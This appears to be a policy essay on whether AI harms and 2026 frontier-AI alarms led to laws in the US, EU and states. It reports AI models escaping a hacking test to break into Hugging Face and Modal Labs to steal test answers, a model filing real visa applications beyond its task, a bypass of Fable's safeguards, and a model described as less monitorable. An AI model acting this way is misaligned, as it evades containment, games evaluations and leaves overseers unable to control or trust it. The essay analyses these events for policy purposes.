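Nobody knows how many deaths chatbots contribute to. Some of their hundreds of millions of users would have died by suicide whatever the software did, and plaintiffs select the most disturbing transcripts for their lawsuits. It was similarly difficult to attribute deaths to Vioxx, but with chatbots the public can read transcripts.

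### Harms that changed less

Two other harms received plenty of attention but led to much less legislation. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family because face recognition software had wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. The *New York Times* reported his story that June, and a day later members of Congress introduced a bill to stop federal agencies from using the technology. The bill never came to a vote. The idea of a ban predated the arrest, since San Francisco had banned its own police from using face recognition in 2019.

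Some states did act, but not all of the rules lasted. In July 2021, Virginia barred local police from using face recognition without specific legislative permission, then gave them permission a year later. In Detroit, the police agreed in a 2024 lawsuit settlement not to arrest people based on a face recognition result alone.

The response to cloned voices shows that existing powers can make a new law unnecessary. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire got automated calls imitating President Biden's voice and telling them not to vote in the primary. The Federal Communications Commission ruled 18 days later that a 1991 law on automated calls already covered AI voices. The ruling did nothing about criminals who make the calls themselves, such as one who imitates a grandson's voice to defraud his grandmother. Fraud was already illegal, but the callers are hard to catch. The most notable new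 statute that spring, in Tennessee, was built around the music industry's wish to protect singers' voices.

| Harm | Attention | Bill | Law | Dealt with the cause? | Enforced and lasting? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fake nudes at schools | October 2023 | December 2022, then June 2024 | Federal, May 2025 | Partly: covers publishing, not the tools | Removal duty only since May 2026 |
| Grok's images | January 2026 | January 2026, added to an existing bill | EU, July 2026 | Yes | Applies since December 2026 |
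| Chatbots and self-harm | October 2024 | January 2025 (California) | New York, May 2025; California, October 2025 | Partly | Too recent |
| Face recognition arrests | June 2020 | June 2020 (federal) | Some states | Partly | Virginia's ban lasted a year |
| Cloned voices | January 2024 | Several | 1991 law applied to automated calls | Not for personal calls | Hard to enforce |

Children were among the victims of the first three harms, and a company or platform was easy to blame. The police, an influential lobby, were the ones using face recognition. Voice fraudsters are usually anonymous and often abroad. Cost to industry matters as well, since the laws that passed mostly required safeguards that some companies already had. Five cases are too few to separate these explanations, and most laws about the first three harms passed within about 15 months of each other, when politicians of both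 parties were worried about children online.

### Why nobody can count the harms

Incident databases are the obvious place to check whether the harms that led to laws were the most common ones. The best known, the AI Incident Database, relies on volunteers to submit and edit reports, which are mostly news stories. It held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports on 13 October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

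They explain that three things get mixed up in such a count: how often a product does harm per use, how much people use it, and how likely a harm is to be reported. Roughly,

reported incidents = use × harm rate × share reported

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a product has one million users and harms one in 10,000 of them a year, or 100 people, and that the press reports 5 per cent of those harms. The database gains five incidents. The next year the product has twice as many users and harms one in 20,000 of them, but it is in the news, so the press reports 20 per cent of the harms. The product has again harmed 100 people, but the database gains 20 incidents. A legislator looking at the count would think the problem had become four times worse.

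Abraham and colleagues could test the method on driverless cars, because California makes companies report every collision and the miles their cars drive. The incident database had only 75 driverless car incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, and none in 57 per cent of months. On average, reports arrived 170 days late. Driverless car incidents still got more coverage than average, with about 7.5 reports each, compared with 4.4 for the database as a whole. Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistical models can't recover the real risk from press reports, and recommend that panels of experts judge whether a type of harm is rare, spreading or under control.

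Most AI products have no usage data comparable to California's mileage figures, so the same study estimated the use of deepfake tools by counting how many programmers had bookmarked eight open-source projects on GitHub. That may track interest in the tools, but people can use them for fraud without bookmarking the projects.

Press counts can also rise because coverage prompts more coverage. In early 2026 the AI Incident Database called deepfake fraud "a default business model" in a blog post. Four days later the *Guardian* reported in a headline that a study had found such fraud on an industrial scale. Kuran and Sunstein's availability cascades can start this way. The claim may well be true, but the headline added no evidence for it.

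The databases also disagree on what an incident is. The OECD counts events that led to harm, while the AI Incident Database also includes near misses, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) describe in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. They add that nobody has settled whether repeated failures of one model are one incident or many. The Grok episode, for example, could equally be counted as one incident or three million. The OECD's monitor has at least two entries for it, both dated 23 January 2026, one of which gives the incident's dates as 29 December to 9 January.

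Sidhu and colleagues also find that AI has no widely used system for reporting near misses, the kind of information aviation investigators collect before a crash. The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" excludes them too.

Publicity affects what becomes an AI incident as well as how often incidents are reported. Shaffer Shane (2023), in *AI incidents and 'networked trouble'*, argues that people create AI incidents as much as they discover them. In September 2020 a Twitter user posted two tall images, each with Barack Obama's face at one end and the Republican senator Mitch McConnell's at the other. Twitter's cropping software picked McConnell both times. Thousands of people could repeat the test with their own pictures, and the company soon gave up automatic cropping, though no law required it to. Asking Grok to undress someone was just as easy to repeat and to photograph. Someone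 wrongly rejected for a job by software has no such demonstration to post and may never learn that software was involved, so the case is unlikely to reach the press or the incident databases.

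## How did governments respond to the frontier AI alarms of 2026?

Grok's images and the companion chatbots harmed identifiable people. The worry about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, is mostly about disasters that have not happened yet, such as software attacking a power grid. The European Union, California and New York had still all regulated these models before the first alarm of 2026, so regulation does not require visible harm.

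### Laws that no disaster prompted

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI systems by purpose. It set strict requirements for software that screens job applicants, but most chatbots only had to tell people they were talking to a machine. A model that can screen applicants, write code and answer medical questions doesn't fit a single category, and some governments had noticed this before ChatGPT. On 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, member states agreed on a position that already had a section on "general purpose AI", though it left most of the detail for later.

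ChatGPT made it urgent for the EU to regulate the models that underlie AI products. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the EU "scrambled to modify its AI Act" in 2023. That June the European Parliament voted to put duties on the companies that build these models. In the autumn France, Germany and Italy argued that codes of conduct would be enough, and for some weeks the disagreement threatened the whole bill. Under the compromise of December 2023, developers of general-purpose models must document them. Developers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025.

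ChatGPT's release changed the content of the EU's AI law more than its date, and it did so because the product was popular. The same release alarmed the US Congress. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, spent much of 2023 organising off-the-record meetings on AI for senators, but no general AI law followed. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, call the secrecy a consequential mistake. It probably mattered more that the EU was already negotiating a bill, to which it could add a chapter, and Congress was not.

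In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have made developers guard against catastrophic harm and be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Newsom vetoed it, asked a group of academics for advice, and signed a milder law a year later. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, the law mainly requires developers to publish a plan for finding and reducing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as outcomes that could kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

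New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025. Illinois legislators passed a third shortly before June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Illinois acted after the first of the year's alarms, so it is weaker evidence that states act without one.

In these states, the bills had persistent sponsors and one party held a comfortable majority in the legislature. The laws were also easy to comply with because the leading developers already published safety plans. Laws like these can evidently pass without a disaster, but Newsom's veto suggests that this is harder for stricter ones.

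The federal government was instead trying to reduce AI regulation. The Trump administration rescinded a 2023 order that had made frontier companies share safety-test results with the government. It also tried to stop states from regulating AI. Broadband Breakfast's *California Rep. Calls for Guardrails as Preemption Fight Shapes AI Talks* describes two attempts to get Congress to freeze state AI laws for ten years. The Senate rejected one by 99 votes to 1, and the other failed to get into the annual defence bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered officials to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states with AI laws they considered onerous. That effort had stalled in the courts by June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*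 reports that the White House also wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon".

### Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. The company gave it only to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems first. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that the announcement alarmed national security officials, as well as financial regulators who feared attacks on banks. The administration's hands-off approach began to change, although Mythos had caused no disaster.

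Mythos does not fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event well, because Anthropic chose the date and how to describe the danger. It demonstrated a dangerous capability, but the alarm came from a company holding a product back, the opposite of a permissive release. Officials could easily have dismissed it as marketing. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". But the heads of the National Security Agency and the CIA, who were harder to accuse of a commercial motive, both expressed grave concern about what the newest models could do.

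On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It directed agencies to strengthen their networks and set up a classified process for evaluating what frontier models could do in a cyberattack. It invited companies to give the government access to new models 30 days before release, and stated that it did not authorise any mandatory licence or permit. OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed voluntarily in August 2024 to let a Commerce Department institute test their models before release.

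The administration then took a much more forceful step. After Amazon found a way round the safeguards on Fable, the version of Mythos that Anthropic had built for the public, it imposed export controls on both models. Anthropic had to switch them off for everyone, including its own staff. The controls must have come after Fable's launch on 9 June, a week after the executive order, so Kahn and Forlini are wrong to place them in the same week as the order.

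Kahn and Forlini report that the government lifted the controls two weeks later. By then, Anthropic had strengthened Fable's safeguards and agreed to help develop a common scale for rating how serious such workarounds are. Around the same time, OpenAI said that the government had asked it to hold back GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July, after talks about safeguards.

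The administration didn't need Congress, just as the FAA didn't when it grounded the 737 MAX 9. But the FAA has rules about what makes an aircraft unfit to fly, and no statute defined what made a model too dangerous to sell. Although the administration denied that it was running a licensing system, a company that had seen Fable disappear had good reason to ask before releasing its next model. LawAI, a legal research group, argued that the Fable episode showed the need for a statute to deal with such risks openly and on a sound legal basis. Other countries were also uneasy. The day after OpenAI's disclosure in July, Reuters reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to counter talk of a "kill switch" on US technology.

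The Mythos announcement probably brought the federal response forward by a few months, or by longer if officials would not have recognised the danger without a company pointing it out. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that officials decided GPT-5.6 had abilities similar to those that had led to the restrictions on Anthropic. They would therefore have faced much the same question by July even without Mythos.

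### The Hugging Face intrusion

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into part of its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no tampering with its public models and did not know whose agent it was.

Five days later OpenAI disclosed that the intruders were two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability when they got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that they also broke into another company, Modal Labs.

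The break-in had not changed since 16 July, but by 21 July there was a company to blame. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, was among the first to call for mandatory testing. Kahn and Forlini quote several safety researchers who hoped that the incident would finally push governments to act.

The accident happened in a test, not through an unsafe release. OpenAI had never meant to sell the prototype, so a rule about what companies may release would not have applied to it. OpenAI put GPT-5.6 Sol on sale only after talks with the government about the public version's safeguards, but those talks did not prevent the accident inside the company. Peter Wallich, who used to work for Britain's AI Security Institute, told Fortune that most AI regulation does not cover what developers do with models internally.

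People also drew opposite lessons from the intrusion, as they had from Three Mile Island. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because studying an attack looks much like preparing one. The company used an openly available Chinese model instead. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that defenders need open models without such restrictions. Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, thought governments were more likely to restrict open models, and that they would then have a duty to protect the people who could no longer use those models to defend themselves.

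### What was already under way

Two House bills appeared on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion. That was too little time to write either from scratch, so neither can be credited to the intrusion alone.

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), the bill would require companies with at least $500 million a year in AI revenue to be able to shut down or slow their most expensive models. The secretary of homeland security could order them to do so if, for example, a model evaded shutdown, caused at least ten deaths or did $100 million of damage. Fines could reach $20 million a day. Lieu cited both the intrusion and the White House's restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI. The California bill that Newsom vetoed in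 2024 had also included a shutdown requirement, and in June Moran had already introduced a bill on reporting AI incidents.

The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, has an even clearer history. On 4 June they had published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the draft included several older bipartisan bills, one of which would give the government's AI testing centre a statutory basis. The draft also copied California's thresholds for a catastrophe, 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

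The draft would also have displaced state laws on AI development for three years, including the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. This drew opposition. Lieu, Foushee and Gottheimer (2026), in *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI*, rejected the draft on behalf of House Democrats' AI commission the day it came out. Brad Carson, who leads a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, called preemption a "generational mistake", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The state laws had given Congress a model to copy, but they had also become a subject of dispute there.

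The July bill kept the core of the draft and cut the sections on the workforce, research and whistleblowers. Developers would have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and the largest would need independent audits. The bill narrowed preemption to state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Its most important addition would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the company was only using it internally. Because this would be the federal government's only way to restrict a model on those grounds, it looks more like a response to the June export controls than to the intrusion.

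The intrusion probably came too late to shape the bill's text. In August one of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, said he wanted to add rules on how developers contain the models they are testing (Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). The existing text was based only on the assumption that developers would contain them.

| Proposal | Published | What existed before the disclosure | What the intrusion probably added |
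| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hawley–Blumenthal testing programme | September 2025 | The whole bill | An argument for holding a vote |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | June 2026 | The whole bill | An argument |
| FRONTIER Act | 23 July 2026 | The June draft and most of the revision | A later push for containment rules |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July 2026 | The idea, and probably much of the text | Perhaps the date |
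| SAFE AI Act | Outline, 19 November 2026 | State laws to copy | One of the sponsors' main arguments |

An off switch might not have helped in July. According to Nolan, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own test. A developer can't switch off a model it doesn't know has escaped, so better monitoring and faster reporting would have helped more. The Kill Switch Act also includes incident reporting, which is probably more useful than the off switch.

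### "Pacing the Frontier"

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They particularly feared that AI systems would design their own successors faster than people could understand or control them.

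The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that would make a slowdown possible, such as ways to check that every company was complying, but it did not ask anyone to slow down. The signatories explained that no single developer could realistically stop while its competitors continued.

In most earlier cases, the industry resisted new rules until a scandal weakened it. In 2026, part of the industry asked for government help with research and diplomacy, but not for a law that would bind it the following year. The intrusion may explain the number of signatures better than the idea does, because the idea was not new. On 4 June, Anthropic had called for an internationally coordinated way to pause development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the intrusion was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had made the company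 pause its own training.

The sponsors of the three state laws went further on 3 September. In *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down* (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026), they asked the companies to negotiate a pacing agreement among themselves, with outside verification, because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. They were in effect conceding that the laws they had just passed were not enough.

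### "Hoax"

In early September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten human existence. According to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), these warnings revived the bills from the summer. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked for a vote on their year-old bill, which would have the Energy Department test advanced models. They wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any doubt about the danger.

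On 14 September Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever wanted regulation that could bankrupt them. A company may want a rule that binds its competitors too, as airlines sometimes do. Trump also wrote that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies, which the export controls had shown to be at least partly true.

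House Speaker Mike Johnson argued more carefully that the companies could regulate themselves and slow down if they wanted to, and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China (Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026)). The concern about China is serious, and the companies share it. But "Pacing the Frontier" contradicts his main argument, because its signatories had said that they couldn't slow down separately.

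Eleven AI bills cleared committee in Congress over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The House did pass a bill on 16 September on the cost of supplying data centres with electricity. In the Senate, John Thune, the Republican leader, was working on an AI bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar but had not released it, and his deputy did not expect a vote. According to Roll Call, no bill had a critical mass of support. The House then went into recess until after the election.

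Regulators kept using their existing powers, as the states did over Grok's images. In October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation begun that summer into possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the FTC sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The FTC can punish a company for misleading customers about safety, but it has no general power to decide how developers should contain a model during testing.

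### The election

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control on 3 January 2027. Hickok and Rotenberg report that more than half of voters told exit pollsters that AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. The question combined AI with data centres, and some of those voters were probably thinking about their electricity bills, so the result doesn't show how many wanted rules for frontier models.

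The election changed the politics stream more than any of the alarms had. AI became an issue in the contest to lead the Senate Democrats. On 19 November Senator John Hickenlooper wrote to the two candidates that the Senate was "acting too slowly". He proposed a select committee on AI and asked them to consider banning AI systems that improve themselves (Sen. Hickenlooper's office, 2026). One of the candidates, Chris Van Hollen, replied with a plan to require independent evaluations and make developers liable for the risks they create (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Members of the new majority are also planning investigations, in which they will be able to subpoena witnesses (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*).

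The same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published the outline of a rival to the FRONTIER Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, describes the SAFE AI Act as requiring safety plans and incident reports, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act has most of the same elements, so by November the House had two bipartisan proposals with largely the same requirements for frontier developers. The main difference was that the SAFE AI Act would let states adopt stronger rules.

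Jacobs justified her bill by saying that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Four months after the intrusion, legislators were still using it to argue for legislation.

### The five outcomes

By the end of November, Congress had passed no law on frontier AI safety, and its members were discussing what to do in January.

| Outcome | Mythos, April | Hugging Face intrusion, July |
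| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | Strong among security officials and financial regulators | Strong in Congress and inside the AI companies |
| Bills proposed | The June draft, partly built from older bills | Two bills in two days, both with earlier roots, and an outline in November |
| Law enacted | No federal statute; an executive order in June; Illinois's law, perhaps for other reasons | No federal statute |
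| Content | Voluntary testing for hacking ability | No new federal rule on containing models under test |
| Enforced and lasting? | Export controls imposed, then lifted within weeks | Too early to say |

Within two months, Mythos had changed what the federal government did, even though it caused no damage. The intrusion did some damage and had a company to blame, but so far it has mostly changed what people in Congress say. One reason for the difference is that the executive branch can act alone, while a bill needs the House, 60 votes in the Senate and usually the president's signature. A president could also undo the federal response to Mythos just as quickly, because a president can revoke an executive order alone, as happened with the 2023 order on safety tests.

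It is too early to measure how much the intrusion sped up federal legislation. If Congress passes a version of the FRONTIER Act in 2027, the June draft, the state laws it copied, and an election in which many voters were worried about data centres will also have contributed.

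## What does this predict for AI policy windows?

Congress passed no law on frontier AI after the alarms of 2026, and some people expect it to act only after something much worse. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told NDTV that the head of a leading AI company had privately called a Chernobyl-scale disaster the best case, because it would get governments to regulate. Russell explains in Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* that in the executive's other scenario, governments never step in.

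Russell has not named the executive, so nobody can check the story. Chernobyl also only partly supports the forecast, because the conventions that quickly followed it did not require safer reactors.

### Can anyone rely on a warning shot?

In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, Holly Elmore (2025) criticises campaigners who hope that a small disaster will persuade people for them. Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks an event works as a warning only if people already know what it would mean, recognise it quickly and can see what to do next. She imagines an AI system that controls hospital equipment and kills several thousand intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest.

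Vioxx fits her account, because no doctor could tell which heart attacks the drug had caused, and Congress took three years to respond. The 1937 poisoning fits it less well. The public was unprepared, since hardly anyone outside the affected industries had followed the drug bill before the deaths, but FDA officials were prepared and explained what the deaths meant. In the Cambridge Analytica experiment, people who started with little anger at technology companies changed their views the most. So it may be enough for a few people in the right jobs to understand a danger beforehand. But a poisoned medicine is much easier to explain than an AI system that evades its developer's controls, so AI campaigners probably need a better-informed public than the FDA did.

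In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, the writer Gwern Branwen makes a more basic objection, that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so anyone who doubts the danger can call it a minor bug. Gwern's example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023. Microsoft patched it, and people made jokes and songs about it. Birkland has a similar difficulty with disasters, so he calls them only potential focusing events until their effects are known.

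Events after the Hugging Face intrusion give some support to Gwern's view. OpenAI launched a more powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, six weeks after admitting that its models were responsible. Blumenthal was arguing for his own bill, but a letter from his office (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026) notes that OpenAI itself described Astra as "less monitorable", and that safety researchers thought the change could make a similar investigation harder next time.

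The federal government, however, reacted more firmly to a later and much less serious incident. In tests in May and August, an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. After Anthropic disclosed this in October, the White House's new AI task force said that developers must report incidents immediately, and it put a Pentagon official in charge of designing a way to do so (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). If officials had been getting used to near misses, they would probably have ignored this one.

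Gwern goes too far in concluding that there will be no warning shots. People can agree in advance which events they will take seriously. The NTSB has to investigate every civil aviation accident, so an airline can't prevent an inquiry by persuading everyone that a crash was a fluke.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect warnings but doubt that governments would respond well to them. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that if a weak AI system caused a disaster that people survived, this would not prove that a far stronger system is dangerous. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies could blame the terrorist and ask to build better AI for defence. They add that governments did not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though COVID-19 had drawn attention to pandemics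 and scientists still argue over whether it came from a laboratory.

Yudkowsky and Soares are right that responses often miss the cause. The 1962 drug law required proof that medicines worked, although thalidomide did work, and some states loosened their gun laws after mass shootings. Their example of misdirection, the American invasion of Iraq after September 11, also shows how a strict AI law might pass. Some officials had wanted to topple the Iraqi government before the attacks, and used the attacks as an opportunity to do it. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that people with a ready plan to restrict AI could use a modest accident in the same way, which is why they want preparation to start now.

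Other campaigners think that regulation does not require a disaster. A dangerous drug rarely threatens the politicians who regulate it, but an AI system that escaped human control could kill them too. Leaders who understood this would treat the risk like the threat of war. These campaigners usually compare AI to nuclear weapons, which governments quickly recognised as a danger to themselves.

This view is partly right, because the EU, California and New York regulated frontier AI without a disaster. But the state laws require little that the leading companies were not already doing. The nuclear comparison is also weaker than it looks, because American bombs had destroyed two cities before the United States and the Soviet Union began to discuss disarmament. Even then, both countries said they wanted it but could not agree on the details. Leaders also have to believe they are in danger, and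 Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax".

### The argument for provoking a law

If governments act only after visible harm, it might seem sensible to let some harm happen early. The argument is strongest if one assumes that advanced AI could kill everyone. Today's weaker systems can do only limited damage, but if a careful company prevents their small failures, the public sees no reason for a law until systems can cause irreversible harm. On this reasoning, a company that released an unsafe product now, or a researcher who kept quiet about a flaw, might save far more people than the product hurt. Grok's images led to an EU ban within seven months, so restrictions can quickly follow a permissive release.

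The reasoning can be written as a condition. A release meant to provoke a law does more good than harm only if

S × r × L > H + k × L

S is how many years sooner, on average, an effective rule arrives because of the release, r is how much that rule would reduce the yearly chance of catastrophe, and L is the loss if the catastrophe happens. H is the direct harm from the release, and k is how much the release raises the chance of catastrophe.

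Suppose, with invented numbers, that an effective rule would remove a 1 per cent yearly chance that all eight billion people are killed, and that the release has a one in ten chance of bringing the rule forward by three years. S is then 0.3 years, and the release saves 24 million lives on average, so it would seem justified even if it caused an accident that killed thousands.

That is a reason to doubt the calculation. L is so large that H hardly matters, and the result depends almost entirely on S and k, which nobody can measure. S would be zero if the release also had a one in ten chance of delaying the rule by three years, and the benefit would also disappear if the release raised the chance of catastrophe by 0.3 percentage points.

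### Where the argument breaks down

The earlier cases give good reasons to doubt that S is positive. Ride-hailing companies began by breaking the rules, and by 2018, laws in 41 states had taken powers away from cities. Arizona wrote its permissive rules for driverless cars into statute after one killed a pedestrian. A federal AI law could also restrict and legalise at once. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a dangerous model but would also displace some state rules for developers. According to BillTrack50, a legislation-tracking service, states would keep their powers over consumer protection and the protection of minors.

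Rules also tend to target the harm that prompted them. The EU responded to Grok by banning tools for making sexual deepfakes, which does not address the risk of losing control of a powerful model. Someone who wanted to prompt a law against catastrophe would have to cause an accident that resembled one, and the accident would be more dangerous the more closely it did.

The risk to k is greatest when a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Inspectors recovered nearly all of the Elixir Sulfanilamide in 1937, but nobody can recover published weights, because anyone who has downloaded them can copy them. Anthropic could switch off Fable for everyone in June because the model ran on computers it controlled. A new law could stop the next release of weights but would not remove the models already in circulation.

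This also matters for ordinary models. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes how University of Toronto researchers demonstrated in June that publicly available models, running on local machines, could power a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. The Morris worm of 1988 caused damage without this ability.

Officials have acted fastest when the victims had not chosen the risk, as with the pedestrians hit by driverless cars. A deliberate provocation would therefore work best if it harmed such people, who are also the people it would wrong most. American drug companies have needed patients' consent to test drugs on them since 1962, and a provocation would be an experiment on the public without that consent. Russell has said much the same about the race to build advanced AI, telling AFP that governments were letting companies "play Russian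 roulette with every human being on earth" (Fortune, 2026).

Doing nothing also exposes people to risk without their consent, as a defender of provocation could point out. That is a reason to ask governments to act, since they at least answer to the people at risk. It doesn't give a company or a few researchers the right to decide who should be harmed for everyone's benefit. Keeping quiet about a known flaw is less bad than planting one, but the people who get hurt still haven't consented.

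Provocation would also ruin the credibility of whoever tried it. When GM hired detectives to investigate Ralph Nader, the discovery discredited GM. If emails showed that safety researchers had wanted an accident, the scandal would be about them. Trump's former AI adviser has already accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain favourable regulation, and proof of a staged accident would make that charge believable for years.

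Finally, nobody can choose the size of the harm. An accident that is too small looks like a bug. A very large one could leave the government unable to write careful rules and the public interested in little except recovery. Even when an accident falls between these extremes, people learn from it only if they can work out what went wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI companies usually can't. Aviation investigators look for the part that failed after a crash, but AI developers mostly retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare.

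A controlled demonstration is a better way to prompt government action than an unsafe release, because nobody dies if it fails to produce a law. Mythos changed the federal government's behaviour within two months because its developer showed what it could do and withheld it from the public.

### What should happen next

Democrats take control of Congress on 3 January 2027, and Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029. An event in early 2027 would therefore occur under divided government, and a unified government that wanted to regulate AI could not take office before January 2029.

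Congress may pass a frontier AI law without another incident. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, predicted the day after the election that a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models, would pass in the first few months of 2027. He wrote that Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats, and would then need only four Republicans to reach the 60 votes most bills require. He also thought Trump might sign the bill after such a heavy defeat.

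That seems too optimistic. Revell notes in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (2026) that Trump keeps his veto. On Hashim's figures of 56 senators and 261 representatives, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override it. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) reports a warning from Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, that Congress spent years discussing social media after 2016 without meaningfully regulating it. Hashim's forecast will have been wrong if neither chamber has passed a frontier bill by 30 June 2027.

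Divided government is not a serious obstacle by itself. Nine of the laws that followed disasters and corporate failures, in 1958, 1987, 1990, 1996, 2000, 2002, 2007, 2015 and 2020, passed under divided government. This doesn't mean that division helps, since government was divided for most of that period. Unified government isn't sufficient either, as Republicans held the presidency and both chambers throughout 2026 and Congress passed no frontier AI law.

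The table gives rough estimates of the chance that Congress enacts a law with binding duties for frontier developers within two years of an event. They are judgements based on the cases, and they assume that no such law exists when the event happens.

| Event | Divided government: event in early 2027, law by January 2029 | Unified government that favours regulation: event in early 2029, law by early 2031 |
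| --- | --- | --- |
| No new event | 50% | 70% |
| Capability demonstration | 55% | 75% |
| Near miss | 55% | 75% |
| Scandal about concealment | 65% | 80% |
| Lethal incident | 75% | 85% |

Each event's estimated effect is the difference between its row and the first. Even a lethal incident adds only 25 points under divided government, because a law might well pass without one. The incident would probably affect the law's date and content more than its chance of passing.

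**A lethal incident** here means at least ten deaths within a few weeks that official investigators attribute mainly to an AI system. Federal agencies would probably restrict the product within a month, using powers they already have. Within six months, a congressional committee would probably approve a bill that addresses the cause. Congress changed the law within two years of four of the six air disasters compared earlier, although those were famous cases and the usual rate is probably lower. The forecast would look wrong if investigators agreed on the cause and two years passed with no law, or with a law that only funded research. If investigators could not agree, Vioxx would be the better comparison, and it would be unsurprising for a law to take three years or more.

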